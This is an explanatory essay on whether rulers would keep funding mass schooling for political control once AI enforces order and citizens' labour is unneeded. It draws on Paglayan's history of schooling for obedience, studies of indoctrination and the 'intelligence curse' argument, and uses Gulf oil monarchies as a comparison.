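# Would rulers keep funding mass schooling for control once AI enforces order?

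## The question and the terms it needs

Mass schooling is schooling that the state funds or regulates and that reaches most children, above all at primary level. Nearly every country has it today. In *Political Control*, a review of how governments get people to comply, Hassan, Mattingly and Nugent (2022) report that states expanded mass education on average nearly a century before their first transition to democracy, and often while they were recovering from civil conflict. These dates fit badly with the familiar account that mass schooling began when poor people gained the vote and voted for schools. One explanation for the timing is that rulers who had reason to fear their subjects wanted schools to bring up children who would obey.

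If that explanation is even partly right, rulers may have less reason to fund schools in a future where machines do most of the watching and policing and the economy no longer needs most people's work. A ruler who paid for schools to get obedience could then get it another way. Whether the ruler would keep paying depends on how much of the school budget was ever driven by the wish for obedience, and on whether people under constant watch are still worth persuading.

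### Why states pay for schools

Most people would first say that rulers fund schools to build skills, which make workers more productive and so give the state more to tax. Funding schools also wins votes, or in a dictatorship the gratitude of a class the ruler relies on, because parents want schools. Schools can give children from different regions a common language and a national identity. They also prepare soldiers. In *Education and military rivalry*, Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues (2019) found that investment in education is associated with military threats, using data on European countries over 150 years and on a larger set of countries since the Second World War. The last motive is control, a ruler's wish to use schools to make people obey, as distinct from making them productive or winning their gratitude.

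These motives mix in the classroom. A child who learns to read from a poem in praise of the head of state gets a skill, a piece of national culture and a lesson in deference, and the budget doesn't list them separately. National identity and control are especially easy to confuse. Neundorf, Nazrullaeva and colleagues, in *Varieties of Indoctrination*, distinguish them by what the teaching is meant to support. Nation-building focuses on culture, while indoctrination aims to build support for a particular regime, meaning a set of rules for choosing leaders and making policy. A school can teach children to love their country without teaching them that its present rulers should stay.

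Researchers also have to infer rulers' motives from speeches and laws, but as Neundorf and colleagues point out, governments do not carry out everything they announce. Any claim that a ruler built schools for control is therefore an inference, as is any forecast of what happens to schooling when that motive weakens.

### Three ways to get compliance

Hassan and colleagues define political control as any tactic a state uses to seek compliance from society. They classify these tactics by how violent they are and by whether they target material things (bodily safety, money, goods) or immaterial ones such as beliefs and belonging. Democracies use such tactics too, although the most intrusive forms are concentrated in autocracies. Three tools matter most for the question about schools.

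Repression means preventing or punishing opposition by force or threat. It includes killing, imprisonment, harassment and legal obstacles backed by force. Repression is targeted when it is aimed at identified individuals rather than at a whole district, movement or ethnic group regardless of what each member did. Which kind a state can carry out depends partly on how good its information is. Violence can also backfire for a long time. Hassan and colleagues cite research on China finding that people who experienced violent repression during the Cultural Revolution still held stronger anti-regime attitudes about four decades later.

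Co-optation means using benefits such as welfare, jobs or public services to win acquiescence. Hassan and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for benefits that a regime offers potential challengers in return for loyalty. Their term for land, housing or welfare on which ordinary people come to depend is "coercive distribution". The wider sense of co-optation suits a discussion of schools better, because a free school place is itself a benefit to a family. Rulers can openly threaten to withdraw such benefits. In one small Hungarian town that the review describes, the mayor let people on a public-works scheme know that they would lose their places if they failed to support his preferred candidate. A school can serve a ruler in this way even if the children learn nothing about politics there, as long as their parents want the place and fear losing it.

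Indoctrination is deliberate teaching, through schools or the media, meant to make people accept a regime's authority and values. This follows Neundorf and colleagues, who define it as a regime-led process meant to form citizens who support the regime's principles, comply voluntarily and stay loyal in a crisis. In the late nineteenth century the word was a synonym for education, and it became associated with brainwashing only after the First World War. Neundorf and colleagues' definition is closer to the older use. It counts a democracy that teaches tolerance and the habit of voting as indoctrinating too, though the content differs between regimes.

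The two channels do different work. Compulsory schools reach whole cohorts of children at the age when they are easiest to shape, and the effect takes years to arrive. The media mainly reach adults and reinforce what the schools began. Neundorf and colleagues also separate a regime's effort from its success, and they break its capacity to indoctrinate into parts:

- a coherent doctrine, which usually requires a centralised school system;
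- control over teachers and over what they do in class;
- time in the curriculum for political education.

A regime can have all of these and still persuade nobody.

Much of the difficulty lies in the word "voluntarily". A ruler who cares only that people pay their taxes and don't protest has no obvious need for them to do so willingly once machines can guarantee that they comply. But Neundorf and colleagues describe the aim of indoctrination as a commitment that lasts even when the regime performs poorly and rival messages get through. A ruler who expects the machines to fail one day, or someone else to take control of them, might still want that commitment.

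When indoctrination works, how it works also matters. Sometimes it changes minds. After China reformed political education in its high schools, students trusted officials more and thought their country more democratic, according to research that Hassan and colleagues review. In other cases it seems to work as a show of strength. Heavy-handed propaganda in China failed to win people over but made them less inclined to act against the state. Cameras and arrests can also show strength, but they are a much less plausible replacement for lessons that make people trust officials.

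The review also includes infiltration, a tactic in which the state works through informers, neighbourhood committees, unions or local notables. Teachers can be agents of this kind. In Russia, polling stations are often in schools and teachers help to run the vote, and one study found more electoral support for Vladimir Putin where there were more teachers. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a school may be useful to a ruler for its staff, regardless of what pupils learn. Machines that gather information and count votes would be an alternative to teachers for that work.

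Two tools are substitutes if more of one lowers the value of the other, and complements if more of one raises it. Better enforcement machines give a ruler less reason to teach obedience if enforcement and indoctrination are substitutes, and more reason if they are complements. Hassan and colleagues leave the general question open and call for research on it. The best-established result they report, which is not about schools, is that regimes with institutions of co-optation, such as a tame parliament, tend to use less repression. That looks like substitution, though a third factor could explain it. Another study they cite, also not about schools, found that states invested in loyal local bureaucracy where they had support and turned to repression in opposition areas, so one government used both tools at once on different people.

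### Two assumptions that can come apart

The first assumption, *labour unneeded*, is that AI and robots produce nearly everything, so the ruler would lose little output or revenue if all citizens stopped working. Whether this holds cannot be judged from the unemployment rate alone, because people might keep working for one another or because they like it.

The second is *automated enforcement*, in which machines do most of the detecting, predicting and stopping of disobedience, with few human agents. Surveillance alone does not qualify, because a city whose cameras send alerts to ten thousand police officers still depends on those officers, who may refuse to obey. A fair test is whether the ruler could keep order if most of the police stayed at home for a day.

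A state in which machines replace workers and one in which they enforce order both require very capable machines, but either condition can hold without the other. For example, a state could live on the earnings of automated mines, farms and factories while keeping order with ordinary police and conscripts. It would not need its people's labour, but its ruler would still rely on many thousands of armed people to follow orders, even against their own neighbours, and so would have a reason to care what those people learned as children. The ruler could not easily confine the lessons to future police officers, because nobody knows which seven-year-olds will join the police.

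A manufacturing country could automate enforcement and still need workers. Software would read every message, and machines would freeze bank accounts, lock doors and stop cars without waiting for an officer, but factories would still need welders and hospitals would still need nurses. The ruler would therefore still need schools, but might be able to drop the part of the school day that teaches loyalty.

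The first assumption removes most of the economic case for teaching skills. It may also weaken the ruler's interest in the population's welfare generally, an argument some writers call the intelligence curse. The second assumption affects the control motive. Neither directly concerns votes, which will matter wherever elections do, or national identity. Rulers could still need soldiers even if both assumptions hold, since machines that can break up a demonstration may be of little use against a foreign army.

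### What could happen to schools

In one possible future, the state stops paying for schooling, or pays only for a minority of children, and most children learn at home, privately or not at all. In another, mass schooling continues much as it does now, with the same buildings, teachers and morning ceremonies. In a third, only the ideological part survives, in a cheaper form, most likely through AI tutors. An AI tutor is a conversational AI system that teaches pupils individually and adapts to each one. A state that supplied one to every child could keep teaching loyalty without paying for classrooms or a large teaching staff.

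None of these outcomes directly shows what has happened to the control motive. The motive could disappear without schools closing, or the reverse. A ruler might lose all interest in teaching obedience while every child stays in school, because parents vote or employers want graduates. A ruler might also close the schools and indoctrinate harder than before through tutors and the media. Even if schools kept teaching loyalty, that would be weak evidence that the motive had survived, because an hour of patriotic instruction adds almost nothing to the cost of a school that is already running, and a government could leave it on the timetable out of habit.

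For this reason, enrolment figures are a poor test of the theory. A better test would be what schools teach and who controls the teachers. V-Dem's *Varieties of Indoctrination* dataset covers 160 countries from 1945 to 2021. It draws on 760 country experts to measure how political the curriculum is, how centralised the school system is and how tightly the state controls its teachers. If automated enforcement made schooling for obedience redundant, these scores should fall in the states that automate most, even where every child still goes to school. The data end too early to show whether that is happening.

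Both assumptions are still some way from being true in late 2026. In the United States, unemployment was 4 percent in November, and 61.8 percent of adults were working or looking for work (Xinhua, *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November*, 2026). AI systems are improving quickly. Their success rate on the Remote Labor Index, a test of online freelance projects, rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 16.1 percent in July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). But when the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks, none met the standard it sets for employees (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Rulers also still depend on police forces and armies made up of people.

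The two societies described above are hypothetical, and no state has yet met both conditions. The available evidence comes from the history of schooling, formal models of how rulers choose between tools, studies of digital surveillance, and how schools already use AI.

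## Why rulers have used schools to secure obedience

The political scientist Agustina Paglayan argued in *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022) that rulers in Europe and Latin America expanded primary schooling largely because they feared their own populations. Her argument, which she developed in the 2024 book *Raised to Obey*, is the most detailed historical case that rulers used schools for control. Her evidence comes from states where soldiers and police sometimes failed to keep order. It can show what rulers of such states wanted from schools, but it includes no ruler for whom repression always worked.

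### What has to be true before a ruler pays

In Paglayan's account a government can keep order through repression, concessions or indoctrination. Schools are an expensive and slow form of indoctrination, so a government will choose to build them only under certain conditions:

1. Rulers want to keep power and fear that the mass of the population may revolt.
2. They believe that schools can shape children's values and behaviour for life.
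3. An outbreak of mass violence has convinced them that repression and concessions are not enough.
4. The state has the revenue to pay for buildings, teachers and inspectors.
5. They expect to rule long enough to benefit when the children grow up.

Plato, Locke and Rousseau all believed that children could be moulded, so the idea is far older than mass schooling. By the early nineteenth century, reformers in many countries wanted the state to act on it, but for decades most governments did little. Opponents argued that the treasury could not afford schools, or that moral education was a matter for families and the Church. These objections were hard to overcome when there was little unrest, because the existing ways of keeping order seemed to be working.

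Mass violence can persuade rulers to expand schooling because it shows them that the population is more dangerous than they had thought, and it may also show that their own forces are unreliable. In France in the early 1830s, the government sent the National Guard against rioters, and some guardsmen joined the riots. In 1833 the education minister, François Guizot, won parliament's support for a law that required every town to maintain a primary school. Enrolment rose from 32 percent in 1832 to 71 percent by the end of the regime in 1848.

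Concessions have a different weakness, which Paglayan described in an interview with Evans (*Raised to Obey*). After peasant revolts in the 1740s and 1750s, King Frederick II of Prussia reduced the number of days peasants had to work for their landlords. His advisers pointed out that the peasants could still ask for more later, so they proposed schools to make another revolt less likely.

On this reasoning, Paglayan predicts that after a revolt, governments will expand schooling most where repression worked worst. If automated enforcement never failed, a ruler would lose one of the main reasons for building schools.

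Many rulers also fail to meet the conditions about money and time. A government that expects to fall within five years gains nothing from teaching seven-year-olds to obey, however frightened it is.

### How schools were supposed to produce obedience

Reformers expected schools to influence children in three ways. One was to make them content with what they had. Lessons praised moderation and self-sacrifice and taught that happiness came from accepting one's place. Most children's education ended with primary school, because secondary schools and universities were for the upper classes. Frederick II wanted village children to learn enough religion and morals that they would not steal or murder, but he worried that if they learned too much they would leave for the cities and try to become clerks.

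Schools also taught children to expect punishment. Teachers punished children for speaking out of turn or questioning the teacher in the same way as for lying or stealing. They praised children in public for sitting quietly and finishing their work. Children were supposed to conclude that obedience was in their own interest.

Schools also instilled obedience through habit. Children came every day, followed a timetable and marched in silence from the classroom to the break room. In *Mass Education Was Designed to Quash Critical Thinking*, Paglayan told Girardot that even spelling exercises could help when the words to spell were "duty" and "order". Habit didn't require belief, since a boy who thought the moral lessons were nonsense would still have spent years lining up when an adult told him to. An AI tutor may not be able to supply this kind of routine, which depends on a building, a timetable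 and other children.

The Prussian reformer Johann Felbiger, who advised Frederick II, wanted schools to secure obedience through belief. Kling's *Obedience School* quotes his 1768 manual for teachers from Paglayan's book. The manual had pupils memorise answers stating that rulers hold their power from God and that to resist authority is to rebel against the divine order. Felbiger told the king that despotic methods would not make pupils obey, and that the schoolmaster had to convince them that following his wishes was useful and right. Only then would they obey "even in situations where force is absent", and continue to do so as adults.

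Felbiger's argument was practical, though it fits poorly with how much schools of the time punished pupils. An eighteenth-century king could not see most of what his subjects did, so a subject who obeyed only under threat would disobey much of the time. The argument's value to a ruler therefore depends on how often force is absent.

Governments knew that schooling could also give poor children ambitions. They tried to prevent this by controlling the curriculum, textbooks, teacher training and school inspections. They cared at least as much about teachers' moral character as about their knowledge. Paglayan told Evans that governments in Latin America deliberately recruited women, who had few other jobs open to them and would work for low pay, and whom officials thought docile.

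### Civil wars and enrolment

To test the theory, Paglayan assembled primary enrolment rates for 40 European and Latin American countries from 1828 to 2015 and looked at how they changed after civil wars. She chose civil wars partly because other researchers had already listed them, so she could not pick cases that suited her. They were also a hard test, since most scholars expected civil war to reduce schooling or leave it unchanged.

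Twenty-three of the countries had a civil war and have enrolment data from before and after it. Twelve of these were undemocratic before, during and after the war. Paglayan used an event study to follow each country from ten years before the war started to twenty years after. She compared its change in enrolment with the change over the same years in countries that had not yet had a civil war. In the 12 undemocratic countries, about 20 percent of children were in primary school just before the war. Within twenty years, enrolment had risen 11.2 percentage points more than in the comparison countries.

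Before the wars, enrolment in the two groups moved roughly in parallel, which makes the comparison more believable. Banking crises had no such effect on enrolment, so the result probably isn't a general effect of national crises. The result also didn't depend on wars that brought liberals to power.

Reading the 11.2 points as an effect of war means assuming that nothing else changed enrolment in the war-torn countries afterwards, which Paglayan calls a strong assumption. Enrolment also depends on whether parents send their children, while her theory is about what governments do. The motive is also unclear from the numbers alone, since enrolment would rise whether a frightened government built schools to indoctrinate rebels' children or to placate their parents.

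Paglayan's study of Chile examines the government's motive for expanding schooling. In January 1859 rebels in Atacama, a northern mining province, rose against the conservative president, Manuel Montt, and at first they outnumbered his troops four to one. The government won in May. Congress had failed to back bills for a national system of primary schools in 1843 and 1849, but it passed one in 1860. Atacama then gained far more state schools for its population than the rest of the country. The government did little more in four other provinces, where it had easily defeated rebellions, than in loyal ones. She estimates that Atacama would have had 26 percent fewer primary schools without the rebellion.

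Other explanations fit this pattern less well. The rebels had wanted the Church kept out of state affairs, but the new schools taught Catholic doctrine, so they were probably not meant to placate the rebels. Neighbouring Coquimbo had the same kind of mining economy but no comparable growth in schools. State revenue was falling when the Atacama schools opened, so the government wasn't simply spending a windfall. Montt had barely mentioned primary schools in his addresses to Congress in 1857 and 1858, but a month after the war he told Congress that its most urgent task was a school system to correct the bad habits of the masses.

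Montt's speech is good evidence of motive because he was explaining his reasons to other members of the elite. The comparison between provinces is weaker than it looks because it rests mainly on Atacama. The elite's fear also did not lead to anything close to universal schooling. In the decade after the new system began in 1863, the share of children enrolled in primary school rose from 12.3 percent to only 19 percent.

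### Rival explanations

Paglayan's main argument against other explanations is that the spread of schooling doesn't match the timing of industrialisation or democracy. Prussia made rural schooling compulsory in 1763, when its economy was still agrarian. England industrialised first, but fewer than 9 percent of English children were enrolled in primary school in the early 1850s, according to figures Kling quotes from the book. Democracy usually arrived decades after the state had taken an interest in schools.

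She also questions the link between schooling and military threats that Aghion and colleagues found. She told Evans that she had reanalysed data behind a claim that enrolment grows after wars between states. The pattern held outside the West, but in Western countries the apparent growth was only a recovery from the wartime fall. As for nation-building, only about half of the first primary education laws in Europe and Latin America required teaching in a common language. Prussia let its Polish-speaking areas teach in Polish. Protestant countries started with more schools and higher literacy, but they did not pass their education laws any earlier.

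These replies are good arguments against treating any single rival theory as a general explanation of the first school laws, but they do not show that the other motives were absent. France's 1833 law, for example, imposed a common language.

England may also complicate the theory. English elites feared disorder too, but in the first half of the nineteenth century many thought mass schooling would make it worse, because people who could read would read radical pamphlets. Continental governments assumed they could control what people read. Paglayan thinks this difference partly explains why England fell behind in schooling. If she is right, fear of revolt leads to mass schooling only when rulers also believe they can control what comes of teaching people to read.

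In *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools*, a largely admiring review of Paglayan's book, Zimmerman (2025) complains that she never makes clear who counts as an elite or how we can know what elites want. He also thinks the United States doesn't fit her argument, because almost all white men could vote by the time the movement for common schools took off in the 1830s, and the American Civil War set off nothing like the school-building that followed civil wars elsewhere. Many reformers and poor families wanted schools for their own reasons, as did Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery.

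Paglayan's article partly answers both points. After Shays' Rebellion, an uprising in Massachusetts in 1786–87, American leaders proposed schools that would teach white people to express discontent through elections instead of revolt, and several states passed early education laws. In Chile, school inspectors kept reporting that parents were indifferent to schooling, so the government was probably not responding to popular demand. But Zimmerman is surely right that demand mattered in the United States, and a theory built on Europe and Latin America doesn't have to explain every country.

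A reviewer for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, questions whether discipline is evidence of indoctrination. A teacher may put desks in rows and punish disruption only so that a class of thirty children can learn. The reviewer also objects that Paglayan treats obedience and skills as alternatives, when a school can teach plenty of both.

In her replies to Evans about rival theories, Paglayan points out that Prussia's early schools required moral education, reading and writing, but not arithmetic. Argentina's curriculum included physics and chemistry, but its supporters in parliament defended science as training in abstract thought, which would help people see for themselves that rebellion was wrong. That is strong evidence of the politicians' motives, but pupils still learned science that could make them more productive workers. The control motive may have been strong enough to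 get a school law through parliament and still have been only one of the reasons later governments kept paying for schools.

Motives are harder to establish now that politicians speak in front of the people they might wish to control. For example, Paglayan sees Donald Trump's 2020 commission on "patriotic education" as a response to that summer's Black Lives Matter protests, while Zimmerman says it responded to the 1619 Project, a *New York Times* series that put slavery at the centre of American history.

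### Did the lessons work?

Paglayan does not claim that schools succeeded in producing obedience. She told Evans that Argentina's schools probably did the opposite of what their founders wanted, by helping to create an educated middle class that later organised revolutions and overthrew the ruling oligarchy. Teachers and families could also resist, and Matus argues in *Is Education Always a Form of Dominance?* that Paglayan's book gives them too small a role. He points to Romania, where teachers opposed Spiru Haret's education reforms, and to the Czech-language schools that served a national revival inside the Austro-Hungarian Empire.

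A ruler can fund schools for control while wrongly believing that they produce obedience, so failures like these don't refute the theory about motives. They matter more for predicting what rulers will do, because a ruler with better information about what schools achieve might stop paying for ones that don't work.

The best evidence that lessons can change political beliefs comes from the Chinese high-school reform mentioned earlier, which introduced new politics textbooks between 2004 and 2010. Each province switched in a single year, and only for pupils starting high school, so students from the same province who were one year apart could study different books. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University and compared those who had used the old and new books, allowing for differences between provinces and between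 year groups.

The new books moved students' views of government, democracy and markets in the direction the government wanted, by around 10 to 20 percent of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). The change was modest but visible in the raw answers. The share of students who rated their trust in local government at four out of five was nearly 12 percentage points higher among those who had used the new books. Their trust in banks, charities and people in general did not change, so the books had not just made them more trusting. VoxEU's *Curriculum and ideology*, an earlier summary by the same researchers, estimated that the new curriculum changed beliefs about how democratic China is by about 25 percent of a standard deviation, compared with only 10 percent for having parents in the Communist Party.

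The new books were less successful with other lessons. They had no clear effect on national identity, and students' attitudes to the environment shifted slightly against the books' aims, though not by enough to rule out chance. Political behaviour, such as voting or joining the Party, did not measurably change either, although students had few chances to vote.

Peking University students are also an unusual group, and only 18.6 percent of those invited answered the main survey. When Cantoni and colleagues gave a paper version to 347 students who had not taken part, the effects were in the same direction as in the main survey on 8 of 12 measures. A more basic limit is that both sets of textbooks came from the same government. The comparison shows what revising political teaching in high school can do, but not what would happen if a state stopped teaching politics, or what primary schools achieve.

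Evidence across countries suggests that the effects of schooling under a regime can outlast the regime. Diwan and Vartanova (2018), in *Does Education Indoctrinate?*, used surveys of about 300,000 people in 96 countries. Education was associated with less deference to authority and more willingness to protest everywhere, but a university education made about twice as much difference in democracies as elsewhere. In countries that had become democracies, education had done less to make people politically liberal if they had studied under the old autocracy. Because the study compared the effect of education within each generation, the result can't be explained simply by older people being more conservative.

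A ruler who fears revolt cares more about behaviour than attitudes. In *Education, Indoctrination, and Mass Mobilization in Autocracies*, Tetteh and Edgell (2024) examined 97 countries during their years as autocracies between 1950 and 2019. They combined the *Varieties of Indoctrination* scores with experts' ratings of the frequency and scale of demonstrations, strikes and sit-ins. They estimate that when a country's indoctrination score is at its highest, pro-democracy mobilisation is about 23 percent lower, and pro-autocracy mobilisation about 97 percent higher, than when the score is at its lowest. They found no clear relationship between indoctrination and protest in general.

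These are correlations, as Tetteh and Edgell stress, and a regime that likes to stage rallies may well politicise its schools too. The link with pro-autocracy mobilisation is the more solid result because it holds whichever single country is left out, while the link with less pro-democracy mobilisation is not statistically significant without Russia.

If indoctrination keeps people off the streets, it may do so without convincing them. Some may stay at home because they think everyone else believes the lessons and nobody would join them. Others may take the lessons as a sign that the regime is strong enough to punish them. Tetteh and Edgell did not try to separate these possibilities. In the Chinese research on heavy-handed propaganda that Diwan and Vartanova summarise, students who were more aware of propaganda were also more convinced that the government could keep order, which fits the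 last explanation.

Tetteh and Edgell also found that, for a given level of indoctrination, autocracies whose people had spent more years in school saw more pro-democracy mobilisation. They estimate that five or six extra years of average schooling would cancel out the difference between the lowest and highest possible indoctrination scores. If these correlations reflect real effects, a ruler who cared only about obedience would want the political lessons without the years of schooling that usually come with them.

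## What changes when citizens' work is not needed

Rulers pay for so many years of schooling partly because skilled workers give the state more to tax. That benefit would mostly disappear if AI and robots produced nearly everything. The evidence on what rulers would do then comes from economic models of such a future and from states that already get their revenue from oil instead of their citizens' work.

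### Which reasons for schooling depend on work

A production function is a formula that relates an economy's output to what goes into producing it. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, writes the one for an industrial economy as Y = A F(K, L). Output (Y) depends on technology (A), capital such as buildings and equipment (K), and labour (L). Capital can grow quickly but the number of workers can't, so workers are scarce and their wages rise as technology improves. If machines could do every job, the formula would become Y = A F(K, L + M), where M stands for the AI systems and robots that do people's work. Korinek adds L and M because either can replace the other. A worker's labour would then be worth only as much as the work of a machine that does the same job, and both would be worth less as companies built more machines.

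The same formula applies to the economic value of a school. Suppose ten years of teaching enable one person to do the work of two. The economy gains as much as it would from one extra machine, which is ready at once. When the machine costs less than ten years of teaching, the school is a bad investment, even though the pupil has learned just as much as before.

The state would also have less interest in what its citizens earn. Korinek expects governments to have to shift taxes from labour to capital, including AI, or to new kinds of value-added tax. A state that funded schooling so that its conscripts could read orders would lose that reason only if machines also replaced its soldiers.

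Rulers might also be unsure whether the change was permanent. Korinek describes several scenarios that he modelled with Donghyun Suh. In one, machines can do all work within 20 years, and wages collapse before then. In another, a burst of automation pushes wages down, but some tasks always remain that machines can't do or that people choose not to give them, so workers eventually become scarce again and wages recover. While wages were low, a ruler could not easily tell which of the two was happening. Closing the primary schools would therefore be risky, because a child who starts school today will not start work for ten years or more.

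Korinek expects universities to suffer most. He thinks basic education may be less affected because it has purposes beyond job skills. He also expects education to keep its civic value, since citizens will need to understand AI to debate how to govern it. That gives citizens a good reason to want schools, but a ruler who fears public debate might see it as a reason to close them.

### The intelligence curse

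Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine predict a much bigger retreat in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of online essays. They start from the claim that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and because they can affect who holds power, by voting or threatening revolt. In most modern economies, states build schools for the first reason. Productive citizens also gain bargaining power, which they use to demand more.

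AI that replaces workers would remove the first reason. The state would tax AI companies and the firms that use their products, and would get almost no revenue from ordinary people. Drago and Laine compare this to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes on its citizens' work. They argue that such a government spends little beyond what it needs to export its oil, and has no financial reason to educate people it doesn't need to tax.

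Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger with AI than with oil. Oil states still need people to run the industry, the bureaucracy and the army, while AI and robots could replace people in all of these. Oil also runs out, which gives its owners a reason to prepare citizens for other work, but AI keeps improving. Some readers object that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine accept that parents might, but reply that "there won't be an incentive to fund schools".

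Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022 taxes on companies supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. If the budgets of rich countries came to look more like those of these two oil producers, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

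Some of their evidence is weak. They cite the Democratic Republic of Congo, where an estimated 73.5 percent of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 despite more than $24 trillion of untapped minerals. But untapped minerals bring in no revenue, and Congo has also had decades of conflict. Norway is a clear exception, which they explain by its stable democracy and capable bureaucracy, both older than its oil industry.

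Autocracies that spend money on their people out of fear are a harder case for Drago and Laine. They accept that this has happened, especially in the Gulf, but doubt it would last in an AI economy, because rulers would still have no financial interest in the population and could return to repression once the danger had passed. They also expect AI to let rulers spot nearly every threat, and cheap autonomous drones to make armed uprisings hopeless.

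That last point concerns enforcement rather than work, so for autocracies their forecast depends heavily on automated enforcement as well as on labour being unneeded. If people could still revolt, the second of their two reasons for looking after people would still apply, and a ruler who feared them would still have cause to spend money on them.

In democracies, people who don't work can still vote. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labour is not highly valued, such as elderly and disabled people. This weakens the idea that support must end when work does, but it is only partly reassuring because today's transfers come from societies in which most adults still work and could strike.

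Prussia made rural schooling compulsory while its economy was still agrarian. This doesn't fit Laine's view, quoted in Drago's earlier version of *The Intelligence Curse*, that industrial states needed an education system to supply skilled workers, while feudal states did best with a small upper class ruling illiterate peasants. A ruler who schooled peasants to make them obey never needed their skills, and would have no reason to stop when skills lost their value.

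But Prussia still needed its peasants to work, even if it didn't need them to read, and a peasant who refused to bring in the harvest cost a landlord money. The oil monarchies of the Gulf are a closer match because foreigners do most of the private-sector work there and the rulers depend much less on their own citizens' labour.

### What oil monarchies spend on schools

Citizens are about a tenth of the population of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven monarchies. They made up 3.5 percent of the private-sector workforce in 2018, according to RANE's *Creating Citizens Out of Subjects* (2018), partly because many Emirati men expected well-paid government jobs. If rulers funded schools only for the economic return, the UAE would have little reason to spend much on its citizens' education.

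The UAE's federal government plans to spend 16.8 billion dirhams on schools and universities in 2027, nearly 19 percent of its budget, according to Al Bayan's *90.1 مليار درهم الميزانية العامة للاتحاد لعام 2027* (2026). That is almost as much as it has set aside for public order and defence together, although the emirates also have their own budgets. Saudi Arabia plans to spend 195 billion riyals of its 1.39 trillion budget on education, or about 14 percent, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *ثلث ميزانية السعودية 2027 للصحة والتعليم* (2026). The plans include an AI assistant to help teachers prepare lessons and seven more distance-learning centres for pupils in remote areas.

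The Saudi share used to be higher. In 2023, education took 17 percent of the Saudi budget, 15.5 percent of the UAE's and 11.5 percent of Kuwait's, according to figures from the investment bank Alpen Capital in Fast Company Middle East's *Saudi Arabia leads the GCC's education sector with $50 billion budget allocation*. Saudi education spending has barely changed in dollars since then, while the rest of the budget has grown. If the two Saudi figures count the same things, education has become a lower priority, but the government is far from abandoning it.

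Equatorial Guinea and Oman had similar resource wealth but developed very differently. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of the two by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. From 1995 to 2014, both countries had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person a year, and each had had the same autocrat since the 1970s, when both were desperately poor. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and the state barely developed apart from the security services.

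These figures cover health, and spending on schools doesn't always follow spending on clinics. But a state with hardly any institutions besides its security services is not running a good school system, so the contrast probably extends to education. It suggests that oil income doesn't determine what a ruler does for the population. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to how much rulers fear for their survival. They argue that a credible threat of revolt leads oil-rich rulers to build a welfare state, as happened in Oman and most of the other Gulf monarchies. They expect rulers who face no such threat to keep the money for a small circle.

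This fits the view, central to Paglayan's theory, that fear makes rulers spend. It is weaker evidence that they spend in order to indoctrinate. An Omani school could have been a benefit that kept parents quiet, even if the lessons mattered little. Knowing what a Gulf ruler wanted pupils to learn helps separate these motives.

### The UAE's attempt to remake its citizens

The political scientist Calvert Jones interviewed members of the UAE's ruling elite, including a ruling monarch, for *Bedouins into Bourgeois* (2017). They were preparing for an economy less dependent on oil, and wanted citizens who would start businesses instead of waiting for government jobs. They also wanted those citizens to be highly patriotic and, in Jones's words, "uninterested in politics" (quoted in the Middle East Institute's *Beyond the Bedouin Path*). So the schools were supposed to teach skills, build national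 identity and support political control.

Jones also tested whether this worked. *Innovators…for the Nation?* summarises her study, which used 2,001 survey responses collected in 2011 and 2012 from schools that had adopted a government reform teaching enterprise as a patriotic duty and schools that had not. She measured the gap between younger and older year groups in each kind of school, then compared the two gaps. This removes the effects of fixed differences between the schools and of ordinary changes as pupils get older. It assumes that, without the reform, the gap would have been the same in both kinds of school.

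Pupils in the reformed schools became more nationalist, but they were no more interested in business and were significantly less inclined to start a business. They were also far more likely to support a right to a government job. Jones calls them "entitled patriots". Pupils who hear every day that the nation is great and that its citizens matter may reasonably conclude that the nation owes them a living.

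A ruler who no longer needed anyone to work would worry little about the failure to produce entrepreneurs, but would worry about the sense of entitlement. People who love their country and expect a share of its wealth are expensive to keep content, and they may turn on a ruler who cuts their share. If machines ran the economy, a ruler might prefer lessons closer to the Prussian ones, which taught children to be content with what they had.

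Jones found that the UAE's wider campaign raised civic pride without prompting demands for democracy. Madawi Al-Rasheed, reviewing Jones's book, objects that it overlooks around a hundred educated Emiratis whom the government has detained since 2011 for demanding political rights. Fear may therefore partly explain why the campaign prompted no such demands. Al-Rasheed also says that the government lets liberal universities flourish once it has made them safe through surveillance and silencing critics.

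The UAE's rulers also still cared about loyalty, even though they gave citizens generous benefits. According to *Manufacturing New Loyalties in the UAE*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), oil money protected the state from widespread discontent. But as the threat of violent extremism grew after the Arab uprisings of 2011, the state intervened more forcefully in social life to suppress certain ideas and secure its citizens' loyalty. The case fits the control motive better than the simple version of the intelligence curse, since the rulers depended little on their citizens' work but still made a large effort to shape those citizens' beliefs.

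### Where the comparison with oil breaks down

Gulf rulers still expect to need skilled citizens because they know that oil income may not last. The UAE's minister of state for financial affairs presented the 2027 education budget as a way to prepare qualified citizens for a fast-changing world. Ministers say such things whatever their motives, but there is some reason to believe this one. In Saudi Arabia, activity outside the oil sector now makes up 57.7 percent of the economy, the highest share on record, according to Xinhua's *Saudi Arabia approves 2027 budget, projects narrower deficit* (2026). A ruler whose income came from machines that kept improving would have no similar reason to invest in people for the future.

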